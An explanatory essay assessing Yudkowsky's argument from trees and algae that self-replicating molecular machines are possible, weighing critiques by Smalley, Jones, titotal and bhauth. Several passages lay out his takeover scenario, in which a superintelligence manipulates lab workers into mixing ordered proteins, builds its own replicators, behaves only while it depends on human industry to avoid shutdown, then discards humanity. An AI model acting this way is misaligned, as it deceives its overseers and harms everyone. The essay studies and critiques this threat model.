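# Trees made of air: Yudkowsky's argument from biology for advanced nanotechnology

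## What Yudkowsky says about trees, and why he says it

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer on artificial intelligence and the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. When he argues about what a very capable AI could build, he sometimes points to plants. A tree uses sunlight to make wood, mostly from material it takes from the air, and its seeds grow into trees that do the same. Algae also grow and reproduce using sunlight and air, though they don't make wood. They are only a few thousandths of a millimetre across, and a population can double in less than a day. Yudkowsky calls such organisms factories, and he means it literally. He argues that they prove self-copying factories that run on light and air are physically possible, and that a clever enough designer should be able to make better ones.

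Yudkowsky expects that a superintelligence would kill everyone if people built it with anything like present methods. A superintelligence is an AI much better than any human at nearly every kind of thinking, including science and engineering. A common objection is that software can't act on the physical world. Trees are part of his answer because they bear on molecular manufacturing, which means using machines of molecular size to make products by placing molecules or atoms where a design specifies.

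Most of what Yudkowsky says about that technology goes back to the American engineer K. Eric Drexler. Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) introduced general readers to the "assembler", a programmable molecular machine that could build almost anything, including another assembler. His technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) presents calculations for gears, computers and manipulator arms made of diamondoid material, a dense, rigid network of strong carbon bonds like that of diamond. Drexler proposed making these parts by mechanosynthesis, the mechanical movement of reactive atoms or molecules to chosen positions so that they bond there. Scientists have disputed the proposal ever since, and nobody has yet built the kind of factory it describes.

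Stated as premises, Yudkowsky's argument runs as follows:

1. Living things are self-replicating molecular factories. They are an existence proof, a case that already exists and so shows that such machines are possible.
2. Biology is only a lower bound, a level that engineers can certainly reach, with the true limit somewhere above it. Evolution searches badly and works in weak materials, so physics allows much better machines than cells.
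3. A superintelligence could find those better designs and build them quickly.

Trees and algae are directly observable evidence for the first premise. For the second, Yudkowsky also needs to explain why evolution stopped short of what physics allows. The third is a forecast about a kind of mind nobody has observed, and trees and algae provide no evidence for it.

### The example from 2022 to 2025

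Yudkowsky told an early version of the story about ten years before its best-known wording. In it, a superintelligence emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order. The proteins combine into an artificial ribosome that takes its instructions from sound. (A ribosome is the part of a cell that reads genetic instructions and links amino acids into proteins.) The artificial ribosome builds a second generation of machines, which builds a third that builds with diamondoid.

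The version most people quote comes from Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons why advanced AI would be lethal. Its second item holds that a powerful enough AI could easily reach "overpowering capabilities independent of human infrastructure". To illustrate this, Yudkowsky again has the AI order proteins by email and persuade an unsuspecting person to mix them. The mixture forms a first small factory, and the machines from that factory build "diamondoid bacteria, that replicate with solar power and atmospheric CHON" (carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen). Trees also get their energy from the sun and most of their material from the air, though the passage doesn't mention them.

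That text also uses "lower bound" in a second sense, which is easy to confuse with the first. Biology is a lower bound on what machines can do, while the bacteria story is a lower bound on what a hostile superintelligence could do. Yudkowsky offers the story as the least to expect, because he thinks something much smarter than he is would find a better plan. This protects it from quibbles over detail, since a critic who refutes one step has not shown that every other route fails. But if nobody, however clever, can make diamondoid replicators, the story is no longer a minimum, just one guess among many.

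*Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (titotal, 2023) starts from the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" and investigates whether the technology is real. titotal is the pen name of a physicist who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum. Yudkowsky replied that he had mostly switched to saying "covalently bonded" bacteria, because "diamondoid" made people panic about the lack of any known way to build a diamond lattice atom by atom. Covalent bonds are the strong kind, in which atoms share electrons. The new term no longer specified diamond, but his claim was still that stronger bonds would make a better machine.

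In a post on X from the same period, which titotal quotes in *Why Yudkowsky is wrong about covalently bonded equivalents*, Yudkowsky describes algae as "tiny microns-wide solar-powered fully self-replicating factories" that run on "general assemblers", by which he means ribosomes. The post contains his whole argument. He says that algae are far less tough than diamond, though diamond is also carbon, because weak forces hold their proteins together, and that a superintelligence should not find it very hard to repurpose ribosomes to build something stronger. "Assembler" is Drexler's word, and applying it to a ribosome makes the cell sound like a machine Drexler had already designed. titotal objected that ribosomes only link amino acids.

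Yudkowsky left plants out of the argument at TED in 2023. A TEDx account put his short talk online early, as bayesed (2023) noted in *TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*. Afterwards, the host asked him to sketch one or two ways an AI might destroy humanity. He began with persuasion and an engineered virus, moved on to synthetic biology, and then asked whether one could go straight past that to a strongly bonded counterpart of living things. As evidence, he mentioned design work on artificial red blood cells that would store oxygen in tiny sapphire vessels. "There's lots and lots of room above biology," he said. He was stating the second premise with hardly any of the first, and a listener who had not already thought of a cell as a machine would have had trouble seeing where it came from.

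The fullest statement is in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the book Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares, the president of his institute. The chapter "Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis" opens with the machinery inside cells: a rotor spun by a flow of protons, a propeller that drives bacteria through liquid, and a protein that walks along a fibre at up to 200 steps a second while hauling cargo. It then describes algae, again as solar-powered factories, and the ribosome as a universal 3D printer, though this time it limits "universal" to the building blocks of life, "at least". The chapter then explains why evolution leaves good designs unfound and why protein is a poor material, before turning to Drexler.

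Yudkowsky and Soares mention trees only near the end, to make a narrower point than they make with algae. They have just claimed that machines of Drexler's kind could copy themselves using sunlight and air, and a reader may wonder how anything solid could come from air. They reply that trees assemble bulk construction material "largely out of thin air". The tree example shows that the atmosphere holds enough usable matter to build something large and hard, while the algae example shows that something microscopic can carry its own instructions and copy itself.

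The supplement is also more cautious than the earlier texts. In *AGI Ruin*, the AI gains overwhelming power without difficulty. In the supplement, the claim that an early superintelligence could build such machines is a "best guess", based on the view that the work is "mostly like a cognitive challenge" and that testing would not take long. The book itself leaves nanotechnology out of its main scenario.

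On 25 October 2025 the podcast *Modern Wisdom* released a long interview with Yudkowsky, *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*. Self-replicating factories come up as one way people could die by accident, if the factories multiply until they overheat the planet or block the sun. One listener, writing afterwards from memory and in their own words, recorded a version of the argument that uses grass, in which a superintelligence could build a self-replicating solar-powered factory because grass already is one. Grass suits a general audience better than algae because everyone has seen it spread.

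### Feynman's trees and Drexler's leaves

The physicist Richard Feynman explained that trees are made mostly from air long before Yudkowsky did. In the first episode of the BBC's *Fun to Imagine*, broadcast on 8 July 1983, he was explaining fire when he turned to where wood comes from. He said that people think trees come out of the ground, but that a tree's substance is carbon, which "comes from the air", as the Amara subtitles to the film have it. Krulwich (2012), in *Trees Come From Out Of The Air, Said Nobel Laureate Richard Feynman*, retold the passage for American public radio. He included the objection that trees drink water from the soil, and Feynman's answer that this water fell from the sky.

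The slogan "trees are made of air" is closer to Feynman's lesson than to anything in the supplement, which qualifies the claim with "largely". Feynman wanted to explain what a flame is, while Yudkowsky and Soares want readers to see air as a supply of building material.

If Anyone Builds It openly takes the form of its argument from Feynman. In a 1959 lecture, "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom", Feynman calculated that every book in the world could fit into a cube one two-hundredth of an inch wide, allowing 100 atoms for each bit of information. He knew the allowance was safe, because DNA stores a bit in about fifty atoms. The book presents this as a model of how to predict technology, and acknowledges that industry has still not reached the density Feynman described. The storage element of a 2-terabyte memory card holds about one fifty-seventh of his library, in a larger space. The precedent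 supports the first premise well, since a living thing shows that such a density is reachable. It gives less support to the second, because Feynman assumed a lower density than nature had already achieved, whereas Yudkowsky's argument requires technology to go far beyond nature.

The comparison with artificial plants comes from Drexler. In *Engines of Creation*, he imagines machines with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the 1980s, which could still outcompete real plants and fill the biosphere with foliage that nothing can eat. In the same passage, he describes tough artificial bacteria that could spread on the wind like pollen. Robert Freitas, an American nanotechnology researcher, later made quantitative estimates for airborne replicators. He also considered whether replicators could be made almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, and so live on air and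 sunlight. The phrase "atmospheric CHON" in *AGI Ruin* refers to Freitas's idea. The name "diamondoid bacteria" seems to be Yudkowsky's own, but the literature had described such machines for years.

### Why an AI would want factories of its own

An AI might not need advanced nanotechnology to kill people, since an engineered disease could kill more of them than existing diseases do. But AI systems run on chips that people make, in buildings that people cool and repair, with electricity from a grid that people maintain. An AI that killed its operators before it could replace them would shut down soon afterward. In a reply on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate takes place, Yudkowsky argued that an AI needs its own manufacturing before it can do without people, so causing a pandemic would not be a substitute for building it.

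He gave the longer version in 2023, in a question session after he appeared on the cryptocurrency podcast *Bankless* (*Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*). A listener saw an apparent contradiction between Yudkowsky's claim that an AI would have no use for humans and his doomsday scenario, in which the AI relied on humans to make things for it. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would need humans only at first. He asked the listener to imagine a billion copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, thinking at 10,000 times human speed and connected only to the internet. They would find human helpers "glacially slow" and would want fast, reliable equipment of their own. Getting people to do the first few jobs would probably be the quickest way to obtain it. Once they had nanofactories, he said, "you don't need the humans anymore".

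David Hoffman, one of the hosts, objected that this depended on advances in robotics that had not happened. Yudkowsky answered that it depended on the AI being smart enough to make those advances itself. He said humans got ahead of other apes by inventing things that had not existed before, not by making cleverer use of grass and trees. The reply is consistent, but it makes the argument depend entirely on the third premise, and it gave listeners who doubted that thinking alone can produce a working factory no new reason to change their minds.

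In the same session, Ryan Sean Adams, the other host, asked why an AI would not leave people alone, as people leave most animals alone. Yudkowsky answered in part that people keep cows because cows turn grass into meat and no engineer can yet design a replacement from scratch. Humans are smarter than cows but have not yet outdone evolution, which had a long head start. He expects superintelligences to outdo evolution, and then they would have no more use for human workers than a farmer would have for cattle if grass could become beef without them.

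This also explains why Yudkowsky's example is a plant, even though a car factory is just as real. A car factory needs steel, roads, workers and parts from hundreds of suppliers, while a seed needs light, air, water and a few minerals. A machine that grew like a plant could start from something tiny and would have no supply chain for people to cut. Ordinary robots could in principle make an AI just as independent, since enough of them could mine, build and repair everything people do now, but human-run industry would need years to build the first few million. In the Modern Wisdom interview, Yudkowsky said that an AI still running in human data centres would avoid doing anything that led people to switch it off. On his account, the AI has a reason to behave for as long as it depends on human industry, and a factory that grows like a plant could make that period very short.

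## What trees and algae prove about molecular machines

### How much of a tree comes from the air

Feynman's lesson about trees holds up well for dry wood. Carbon dioxide enters a leaf through small pores, and pigments inside the leaf absorb sunlight. The leaf uses that energy to split water. The oxygen escapes as gas, while the hydrogen goes into turning carbon dioxide into sugar. The net reaction is:

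6 CO₂ + 6 H₂O → C₆H₁₂O₆ + 6 O₂

For each molecule of glucose, the leaf splits twelve water molecules and forms six new ones. The oxygen gas therefore comes from water. The sugar gets its carbon and oxygen from carbon dioxide, and only its hydrogen from water.

The tree moves the sugar to a thin layer of dividing cells under the bark. There, enzymes (proteins that speed up particular reactions) join glucose units into cellulose, whose long straight chains bundle into stiff fibres. Other enzymes turn some of the sugar into small ring-shaped molecules, which link into lignin, a tangled network that fills the gaps between the fibres. *If Anyone Builds It* calls lignin "the building block of wood", though wood contains more cellulose. Cellulose is about 44% carbon by weight, lignin is a little over 60%, and dry wood is about half carbon.

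A tonne of dry wood holds about 500 kg of carbon. A carbon atom weighs 12 units and a carbon dioxide molecule 44, so the tree needed 500 × 44/12, or about 1,830 kg, of carbon dioxide. Air with 430 parts per million of carbon dioxide holds about 0.8 grams of it per cubic metre, so making the wood took all the carbon dioxide in roughly 2.3 million cubic metres of air, a cube about 130 metres on a side. The tree drew on more air than this, because it burned much of its sugar to stay alive.

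Of that tonne, about 930 kg is carbon and oxygen from carbon dioxide. Another 60 kg is hydrogen, which the tree got from about 540 kg of water. Most of the rest is minerals, which usually make up less than 1%. The book's phrase "largely out of thin air" is fair for dry matter, but about half of a living tree's weight is water, and its leaves lose a few hundred tonnes of water to the air for every tonne of dry matter the tree makes.

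Minerals make up little of a tree's weight, but its molecular machinery depends on them. Wood is mostly a product of that machinery, which has a different composition. Every protein contains nitrogen, and DNA contains both nitrogen and phosphorus. Chlorophyll, the green pigment, has a magnesium atom at its centre, and the cluster of atoms that splits water contains manganese. The tree's roots take all of these elements from the soil. Most trees must get even their nitrogen this way, although it makes up 78% of the air, because they can't break the strong bond between the two atoms in nitrogen gas. Alders and a few other trees house bacteria that can.

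Some organisms come closer to living on air. Spanish moss hangs from branches without touching soil, but it depends on rain and dust for its minerals. Some photosynthetic bacteria take in carbon dioxide and nitrogen gas, but they still need water, phosphorus and iron. No known organism can live on sunlight and atmospheric CHON alone, as the replicators in *AGI Ruin* do. Someone might design machinery that needs nothing else, but trees aren't evidence for it, because they show only that air can supply most of an organism's bulk.

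### Why algae suit the argument better

An oak takes decades and an enormous number of cells to produce its first acorns. A single-celled alga does everything it needs to live and reproduce in a body a few microns (thousandths of a millimetre) wide. Common laboratory strains double in about ten to twenty hours in good conditions, and one fast-growing strain doubles in just over two. At one division every twelve hours, a single cell would have about 16,000 descendants after a week and 268 million after two. This growth soon uses up the light or the nutrients. In large parts of the ocean, algae run short of iron first.

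This makes algae much better evidence than trees for a tiny factory that multiplies quickly, but worse evidence for one that drifts through dry air, since most algae live in water and take their carbon dioxide from it.

Yudkowsky also values algae for how they store instructions. DNA is digital because it is a sequence of four kinds of units. A laboratory can write a new sequence and put it into a cell, and if the cell accepts the new gene, it makes a protein that its ancestors never made. Trees have the same machinery, but it is easier to picture a whole alga as one programmable device.

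### How a ribosome works, and how general it is

A cell gets from a gene to a finished protein in roughly six steps:

1. An enzyme copies a gene from DNA into messenger RNA, a similar molecule that serves as a working copy.
2. A ribosome clamps onto the messenger RNA and finds the place to start. From there it reads three units at a time, and each triplet stands for one amino acid or for "stop".
3. Small adaptor molecules bring the amino acids. One end of each adaptor matches a triplet, and separate enzymes have already attached the right amino acid to the other end.
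4. Adaptors drift in and out of the ribosome at random until one fits the triplet on display. A good fit makes the ribosome change shape and hold on to it.
5. The ribosome joins the growing chain to the new amino acid with a covalent bond, moves along by one triplet and lets the empty adaptor go.
6. At a "stop" triplet, another protein helps release the chain, which folds into its working shape, sometimes with help from other proteins.

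A bacterial ribosome adds 15 to 20 amino acids a second and gets perhaps one in several thousand wrong. Heat keeps the molecules around it moving, and the ribosome selects from those that reach it instead of fetching parts with an arm.

A ribosome only links amino acids, of which there are twenty standard kinds, so titotal would not call it a general assembler. It can't build a gear from a drawing. It can't even make all of another ribosome, which is largely RNA produced by other enzymes, so self-copying requires a whole cell.

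If Anyone Builds It answers that proteins can go on to make things that are not protein. Lignin is a good example, since enzymes make its building blocks and set off the reaction that links them. Bone is another, though the book muddles its description by saying that calcium and phosphorus compounds form a collagen matrix. Collagen is itself a protein, which cells lay down first, and mineral crystals then grow in and around it. In both examples, a machine that makes only protein has led to something hard that is not protein.

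The reply succeeds if "general" describes everything a cell can eventually make, but a cell needs a suitable set of enzymes for each new kind of product. An engineer who wants a new material has to invent reactions that produce it, find proteins that would catalyze them, and work out the DNA that encodes those proteins. Ribosomes can make the proteins cheaply only after the engineer has done all of this design work.

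The same disagreement came up in 1990, when *Critique of Nanotechnology* (Garfinkel, 1990) argued that proteins are almost always single-purpose devices and that none can do all the jobs of Drexler's assembler. Drexler replied that an assembler's arm would hold a variety of specialised tools, each with a standard handle, and that a limited set could build complicated products through many simple steps, as in an ordinary factory. Garfinkel, a science journalist who had studied chemistry, said this only moved the problem, because in biology nearly every molecular fragment needs its own tool. Cells show that a large set of specialised tools can build a great variety of things, but not how small an assembler's set could be.

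### Smalley's question about water

Drexler also used living things as a precedent in a dispute with Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, a family of hollow carbon molecules. In 2001 Smalley argued in *Scientific American* that an assembler would need several tiny fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction, and that these fingers would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go of the atoms. Drexler replied in an open letter. *Nanotechnology* (Baum, 2003) introduced that letter and three more between the two men in *Chemical & Engineering News* on 1 December 2003.

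Drexler wrote in his letter that assemblers, "like enzymes and ribosomes", neither had nor needed such fingers. He proposed to position reactive molecules, not to grip each atom separately. The biological precedent supports this point. A ribosome can make a precise bond without holding every atom because most of the atoms stay attached to their neighbours during the reaction.

Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but asked where the enzymes would come from, whether each nanobot would have a living cell inside it, and how it would detect a damaged enzyme. He also argued that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water and so can't build anything chemically unstable in water. He pointed out that biology makes wood and bone but no steel, aluminium or silicon crystals. A replicator that used water would share the limits of living things, he argued, and for one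 that didn't, Drexler was relying on a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries".

Drexler chose the dry option, designing factories without enzymes or cells. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together in what he called "machine-phase" chemistry, and nearby chemical groups would do some of the work that water and enzymes do in a cell. Controlling position would prevent most unwanted reactions, since molecules would meet only where the designer intended. He expected suitable reactions to run about a million times a second, as reliably as switching in a computer. He also proposed starting with molecular machines that work in liquid and using them to build systems with more control.

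Smalley was not persuaded. He said that pushing two molecules together would usually produce the wrong reaction, and that only "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably. He argued that getting the right reaction would require something very like an enzyme, which would need a liquid.

He overstated the need for water. Chemists carry out many controlled reactions in other liquids. In a 2004 letter, reprinted in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler said he had found no scientist willing to endorse the claim that controlled synthesis requires water. The rule about instability doesn't exclude diamond as a product either, because diamond is stable in water. But diamond would be difficult to build there, because many of the reactive carbon fragments that might form it would react with the water first.

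But Smalley had found a gap in the appeal to biology. Drexler argued from enzymes and ribosomes to factories that would contain neither. Living things show that a molecular machine can guide reactions without holding every atom, but they don't show that dry, rigid machinery can do the same. Drexler had to rely on the calculations in *Nanosystems* for that.

### Jones's soft machines

Richard Jones, a British physicist who wrote *Soft Machines* (2004), shared Smalley's doubts about Drexler's designs but not all of his reasoning. Smalley had described a reaction as a path through a space with a huge number of dimensions, too complicated for a robot arm to follow. Jones argued in *If biology is so smart, how come it never invented the mobile*, a page of posts from his blog, that this objection would rule out ordinary chemistry as well. He compared the energies in that space to a landscape, with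 the starting materials in one valley, the product in another, and a pass between them. Molecules in a flask usually find the pass without help, because the routes over the surrounding mountains take far more energy. Holding one of the molecules in place should make the landscape simpler.

Jones's own objection, in Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* (2004), starts from three conditions that small machines work in. Water is effectively so viscous at that scale that momentum hardly matters. Molecules constantly bombard everything, causing the random jostling called Brownian motion. Surfaces also tend to stick together. A submarine shrunk to that size would shake, bend and probably stick to the first thing it touched.

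Cells use these same conditions. Brownian motion brings adaptors to the ribosome, the forces that make surfaces stick also help proteins fold and fit together, and flexible proteins do work by changing shape. Jones concluded that the success of life is evidence for soft, wet machines, and that rigid ones work "against the grain" of physics at this scale. He thought Drexler's approach broke no physical law but was the least likely to deliver results.

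Drexler's supporters have a fair answer to part of this. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* points out that biology contains girders, bearings, motors and ratchets, so familiar mechanical parts can work at this size. A reply to Jones in *The hard limits of hard nanotech* adds that scanning probe microscopes routinely position their tips with atomic precision at room temperature, despite the vibration. But those microscopes hold the tip with equipment large enough to sit on a bench. In *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, Jones accepts Drexler's calculation that a molecular arm could hold its tip steady to within the width of an atom, but asks whether a complicated machine would still work if its supports wobbled too.

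Another of the six challenges is how Drexler's machinery could take in raw materials while keeping stray water and oxygen out of its interior. Its defenders cite the pumps in cell membranes as evidence that a molecular machine can admit one substance and exclude others. Jones replied that these pumps work because they are flexible, and that they are selective only on average. A cell can tolerate an occasional wrong molecule, but one could permanently damage a machine full of exposed reactive surfaces. Several filters in a row would let fewer wrong molecules through, but someone would still have to design a rigid filter that worked.

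In *Right and wrong lessons from biology* (2006), Jones placed the truth somewhere between two extreme views. One is that cells are the result of random design in poor materials, so engineers should easily beat them. The other is that evolution has come so close to the best solution that biology is an upper limit. Jones admitted that biology makes little use of electric currents carried by electrons over more than a few nanometres, but he leaned towards the second view for the smallest machines. He argued that they were the first problem life had to solve, so evolution has had the longest time to work on them and had the fewest earlier designs to build around.

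This is less reassuring about AI than it may sound. Jones thought the quickest route to advanced nanotechnology was to borrow parts from cells, or to strip down a simple bacterium and re-engineer it. If he is right, a superintelligence would have good reason to start with biology and might never use diamond.

### From wet machines to dry ones

If Anyone Builds It compares this kind of reasoning to that of inventors who spent centuries trying to build flying machines because birds could fly. The comparison is good, and it also shows the limits of an existence proof. Birds proved that something heavier than air could fly, but people needed calculations, models and engines to find out that a propeller could keep a machine in the air.

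Algae prove that a machine a few microns wide can carry its own instructions, collect energy from light, gather materials and make a complete copy of itself in less than a day. Heat and quantum uncertainty therefore don't make such machines impossible. Genetic engineering shows that people can change the instructions and get a different product. No known organism settles whether a replicator could work without liquid water, whether it could work without phosphorus and metals, or whether rigid parts could do what flexible proteins do now. Evidence on these questions has to come from physics and experiment.

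People also can't yet build everything that nature shows to be possible. Jones (2009), in *Challenges in Soft Nanotechnology*, called this gap a "gulf" and judged that no synthetic system could yet copy life's ability to reproduce. An engineer who modifies a living cell can avoid much of that difficulty because the cell already has the working parts it needs to divide, but the designer of a diamondoid replicator would have no working example to modify.

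## Whether machines could be better than living cells

Yudkowsky thinks evolution never produced a diamondoid organism because of the way evolution searches, and that a designer who can plan ahead would not have the same trouble. People have already outdone living things at particular jobs. In *If Anyone Builds It*, he and Soares point to aircraft that carry ten thousand times as much as any bird at more than ten times the speed, and to transistors that switch tens of millions of times faster than neurons. They expect designers to outdo the machinery inside cells as well.

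### How evolution searches

Every new design in nature starts as a copying error in an old one, and it spreads reliably only if it already helps its owner reproduce. Evolution therefore can't go back and redo an early design. In fish, a nerve ran straight from the brain to the gills. Giraffes inherited the same layout, so the nerve to the voice box runs down the neck, around the main artery from the heart and back up, about fifteen feet in all. A shorter route would take several changes at once, each useless without the others. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difficulty with five genes that help only in combination. If one animal in ten carries each gene, only one in 100,000 carries all five, and the combination has almost no chance to spread.

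Even a single useful mutation spreads slowly. If its carriers leave 1 + s times as many offspring as the rest of a population of N, it takes about

T = 2 ln(N)/s

generations to reach everyone. Each generation multiplies the ratio of carriers to non-carriers by 1 + s, so the logarithm of that ratio rises by about s. The ratio starts near 1/N and ends near N, which means the logarithm has to rise by 2 ln(N). For a 3% advantage, which is large for a mutation, and a population of 100,000, Yudkowsky and Soares get 768 generations. The mutation has only about a 6% chance (2s) of spreading at all, because most new mutations die out by bad luck while they are still rare.

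They also mistakenly give 2,763 generations for a population of a million. At a 3% advantage, the formula gives about 921. The larger figure is for a 1% advantage, which Yudkowsky used in the same calculation in his November 2007 essay *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*. The error makes evolution look three times slower than it should, but the argument doesn't depend on this figure.

The length of a generation matters more. At 25 years each, 921 human generations take about 23,000 years, but an alga that divides every twelve hours gets through them in about fifteen months. Microbes also have much larger populations. *Prochlorococcus*, the most common photosynthetic bacterium in the sea, has something like 10²⁷ living cells. If a given unit of DNA is miscopied once in ten billion divisions, any particular pair of errors turns up together in roughly a million of those cells a day. Evolution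 has therefore had far more chances to improve the parts of a microbe than the neck of a giraffe. This fits Jones's view that evolution has worked longest on the smallest machines, and it weakens the part of Yudkowsky's case that matters most. But even microbes cannot evolve a design that requires dozens of changes unless each step along the way is an advantage.

A different genetic code is one such design. Viruses rely on the cell to read their genes in the usual way, so a cell with an altered code could resist them, but evolution would have to change thousands of places in the DNA together. In 2019 researchers in Cambridge, England, made a strain of *E. coli* with more than 18,000 triplets replaced by synonyms. They then removed the adaptors that the unused triplets had needed, and the resulting cells resisted a range of viruses. The 2019 strain grew more slowly than ordinary *E. coli*,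 but the work is good evidence that engineers can make designs that evolution can't reach. The altered bacterium still depends on protein and water, however, so this is evidence only about better cells.

### The wheel

Yudkowsky's own example is the freely rotating wheel. Engineers can easily make one, but by his count it has evolved only three times. One wheel is in ATP synthase, the protein machine that makes a cell's main energy carrier. The other two rotate the tails of bacteria and of archaea, a separate group of single-celled organisms. A wheel and its bearing are useless without each other, so the pair rarely evolves.

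bhauth, a pseudonymous blogger who writes about chemistry and engineering, disputed this in *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials* (2023). Large animals have good reasons not to grow wheels, since blood vessels would twist and rolling beats walking only on smooth ground. Neither problem arises inside a cell. There, bhauth argued, rotation appears wherever it is useful, for instance in proteins that unwind DNA, and it is uncommon only because parts that rock back and forth are smaller and easier to evolve. Some of these proteins turn around a strand of DNA and don't spin on an axle, so they don't clearly refute the count of three.

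Still, the wheel is an awkward example for Yudkowsky, because evolution did produce molecular wheels, which he and Soares call "incredibly thermodynamically efficient". They use that efficiency to show how valuable wheels are, but it also shows that evolution can refine a molecular machine very well once it has one.

### An artificial blood cell on paper

Yudkowsky and Soares use an artificial red blood cell to suggest how much better than biology machines could be. Freitas designed it in the mid-1990s and published the design in 1998. *Respirocytes* (Freitas 2002) describes a sphere one micron across, with 18 billion structural atoms and separate tanks for oxygen, carbon dioxide and water. Tiny rotors with pockets shaped to fit particular molecules would load oxygen in the lungs and release it in the tissues, powered by glucose from the blood.

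Freitas took 100,000 atmospheres as a conservative working stress for flawless diamond or sapphire, then set the tank pressure at 1,000 atmospheres to leave a hundredfold margin. He calculated that the devices would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as natural red cells of the same volume. With the largest dose he thought safe, a person at rest could hold their breath for 3.8 hours.

Nobody has built Freitas's artificial red cell, and he said it couldn't be built until molecular manufacturing existed. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this version might not work, but expect that some other design could far outperform a red cell. They may be right about carrying oxygen, but that job suits diamond unusually well because stronger walls let a tank hold more gas. The device also doesn't copy itself. Human red cells can't divide either, but they come from bone marrow, which grows and repairs itself.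 Freitas compares the device with the red cell but leaves out the systems that make them, which matter most to Yudkowsky's argument.

### What "static cling" gets right and wrong

Yudkowsky also argues that biology is limited by its material. Proteins, he says, stay folded mostly because of van der Waals forces, which are weak, like static cling. He thinks evolution needed this weakness because a small mutation in a loosely held protein often gives a slightly different protein that still works, whereas a change to a tightly bonded structure would more often ruin it. A designer who doesn't work by trial and error could choose stronger bonds.

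Breaking a covalent bond typically takes hundreds of kilojoules per mole, with a carbon–carbon bond taking about 350. A hydrogen bond, the attraction between a slightly positive hydrogen atom and a nearby atom such as oxygen, takes about 10. Van der Waals attractions take about 0.4 to 4. Random heat motion at room temperature supplies about 2.5, which is enough to break many of the weak attractions one at a time but far too little to break a covalent bond.

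titotal objected that Yudkowsky had described proteins wrongly. Covalent bonds link every amino acid in the chain to the next, and hold each amino acid together as well. When the chain folds into a sheet, hydrogen bonds join neighbouring stretches, and titotal counted about nine covalent bonds for each hydrogen bond in a typical diagram. Some proteins also have covalent links between sulphur atoms that pin distant parts of the fold together. It is therefore false that van der Waals forces hold proteins together "rather than covalent bonds", as Yudkowsky had put it. titotal thought that anyone who knew some chemistry would hear "covalently bonded equivalents of biology" and stop listening.

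Yudkowsky replied that a structure breaks at its weakest link, so steel beams joined with sticky tape are only as strong as the tape. He withdrew a separate remark that biology "sticks to" ionic bonds and static cling, because lignin is a counterexample. He also admitted that the individual bonds in bone are about as strong as those in diamond. He thought bone is weaker mainly because its structure is irregular and full of fault lines. The 2025 supplement mentions the covalent backbone only late in the main discussion and in a footnote.

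Two specialists took positions in between. A computational protein engineer called the static-cling picture "obviously incorrect as a matter of fact" but a good analogy for how proteins behave. The engineer expected a protein-like molecule to work over a wider range of temperatures, and in many liquids besides water, if covalent bonds fixed all its important features. An organic chemist agreed that weaker interactions hold many proteins in shape, but said the main ones are hydrogen bonds and the tendency of oily parts to cluster away from water. The chemist added that load-bearing proteins, such as collagen in tendons and keratin in hair, have covalent chains running along their whole length.

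The chemist's comments also show a problem with the sticky-tape comparison. A long row of weak bonds can hold more firmly than one strong bond. If someone pulls on a single long strand in a Kevlar or collagen fibre, the strand snaps before it slides out, because the hydrogen bonds along its sides add up. The energy of one bond is therefore a poor guide to the strength of a fibre.

Weak bonds are also useful. An enzyme has to grip a molecule, help it react and let it go. titotal compared placing atoms with strongly bonding tools to laying bricks in gloves covered with superglue. Cells can also cut a damaged protein into amino acids and reuse them, while a broken diamondoid part would be much harder to recycle. Catalysis is still possible with strong bonds. Chemists have made small, fully covalent catalysts that do the work of enzymes, although the organic chemist said they are generally less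 active.

### Why large diamonds break

bhauth thought the whole comparison between bonds and materials was confused. A perfect crystal has enormous strength in theory, but real pieces contain flaws, and cracks grow from them. Diamond films 6 mm wide and a quarter of a millimetre thick broke at between 230 and 410 megapascals (MPa), and bhauth expected larger pieces to do worse. Spider silk can bear more tension than steel of the same thickness, and the cellulose fibres in wood can bear more than steel of the same weight. Engineers who need strength usually put strong fibres in a softer material that spreads the load, and wood already has that structure.

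A standard formula from fracture mechanics shows how far this objection goes. A brittle material with a crack of length a breaks at a stress of about

σ = √(2Eγ/πa)

where E is its stiffness and γ is the energy needed to create each unit area of new surface. For diamond, a crack 30 microns long gives about 360 MPa, in the middle of the range for those films. A crack 10 nanometres long gives about 20,000 MPa. A machine one micron wide has no room for a 30-micron crack, so if someone could build it with very few flaws, it might come close to diamond's theoretical strength. One of bhauth's readers made a similar point, arguing that control over fine structure would make bond strength the limiting factor again.

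So the films are good evidence against diamond towers or skeletons, but weak evidence against diamondoid bacteria. Another reader asked why an independent economy of tiny machines would need such strength. A solar collector lying on the ground doesn't need a diamond stalk, especially once the machines have consumed the trees that shaded it. Yudkowsky answered, in his exchange with titotal, that tough micron-sized machines could rip through cell membranes and white blood cells. Heat resistance might be another advantage, since ordinary proteins lose their shape at high temperatures.

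### Whether enzymes could make diamond

If diamond is so useful, the absence of animals with diamond bones needs an explanation. Yudkowsky suspected that the right enzymes were hard to find, but that making diamond with them was not physically difficult. He suggested that perhaps three things had to go right at once and evolution never found the combination.

bhauth replied that three mutations would be neither especially hard for evolution nor enough to make diamond. Calcium and phosphate ions dissolve in water, and proteins can carry them to where bone is growing. Carbon has no such convenient form for building diamond. Inside a diamond, each carbon atom bonds to four others, and the fourth bond is the difficult one. Enzymes usually join carbon atoms with help from neighbouring chemical groups, which steady the molecule halfway through the reaction, often by letting a double bond form for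 a moment. A carbon atom already locked to three others in a crystal can't form that double bond. The reaction then needs a very reactive intermediate, such as a radical (a molecule with an unpaired electron), and bhauth argued that enzymes couldn't stabilise it.

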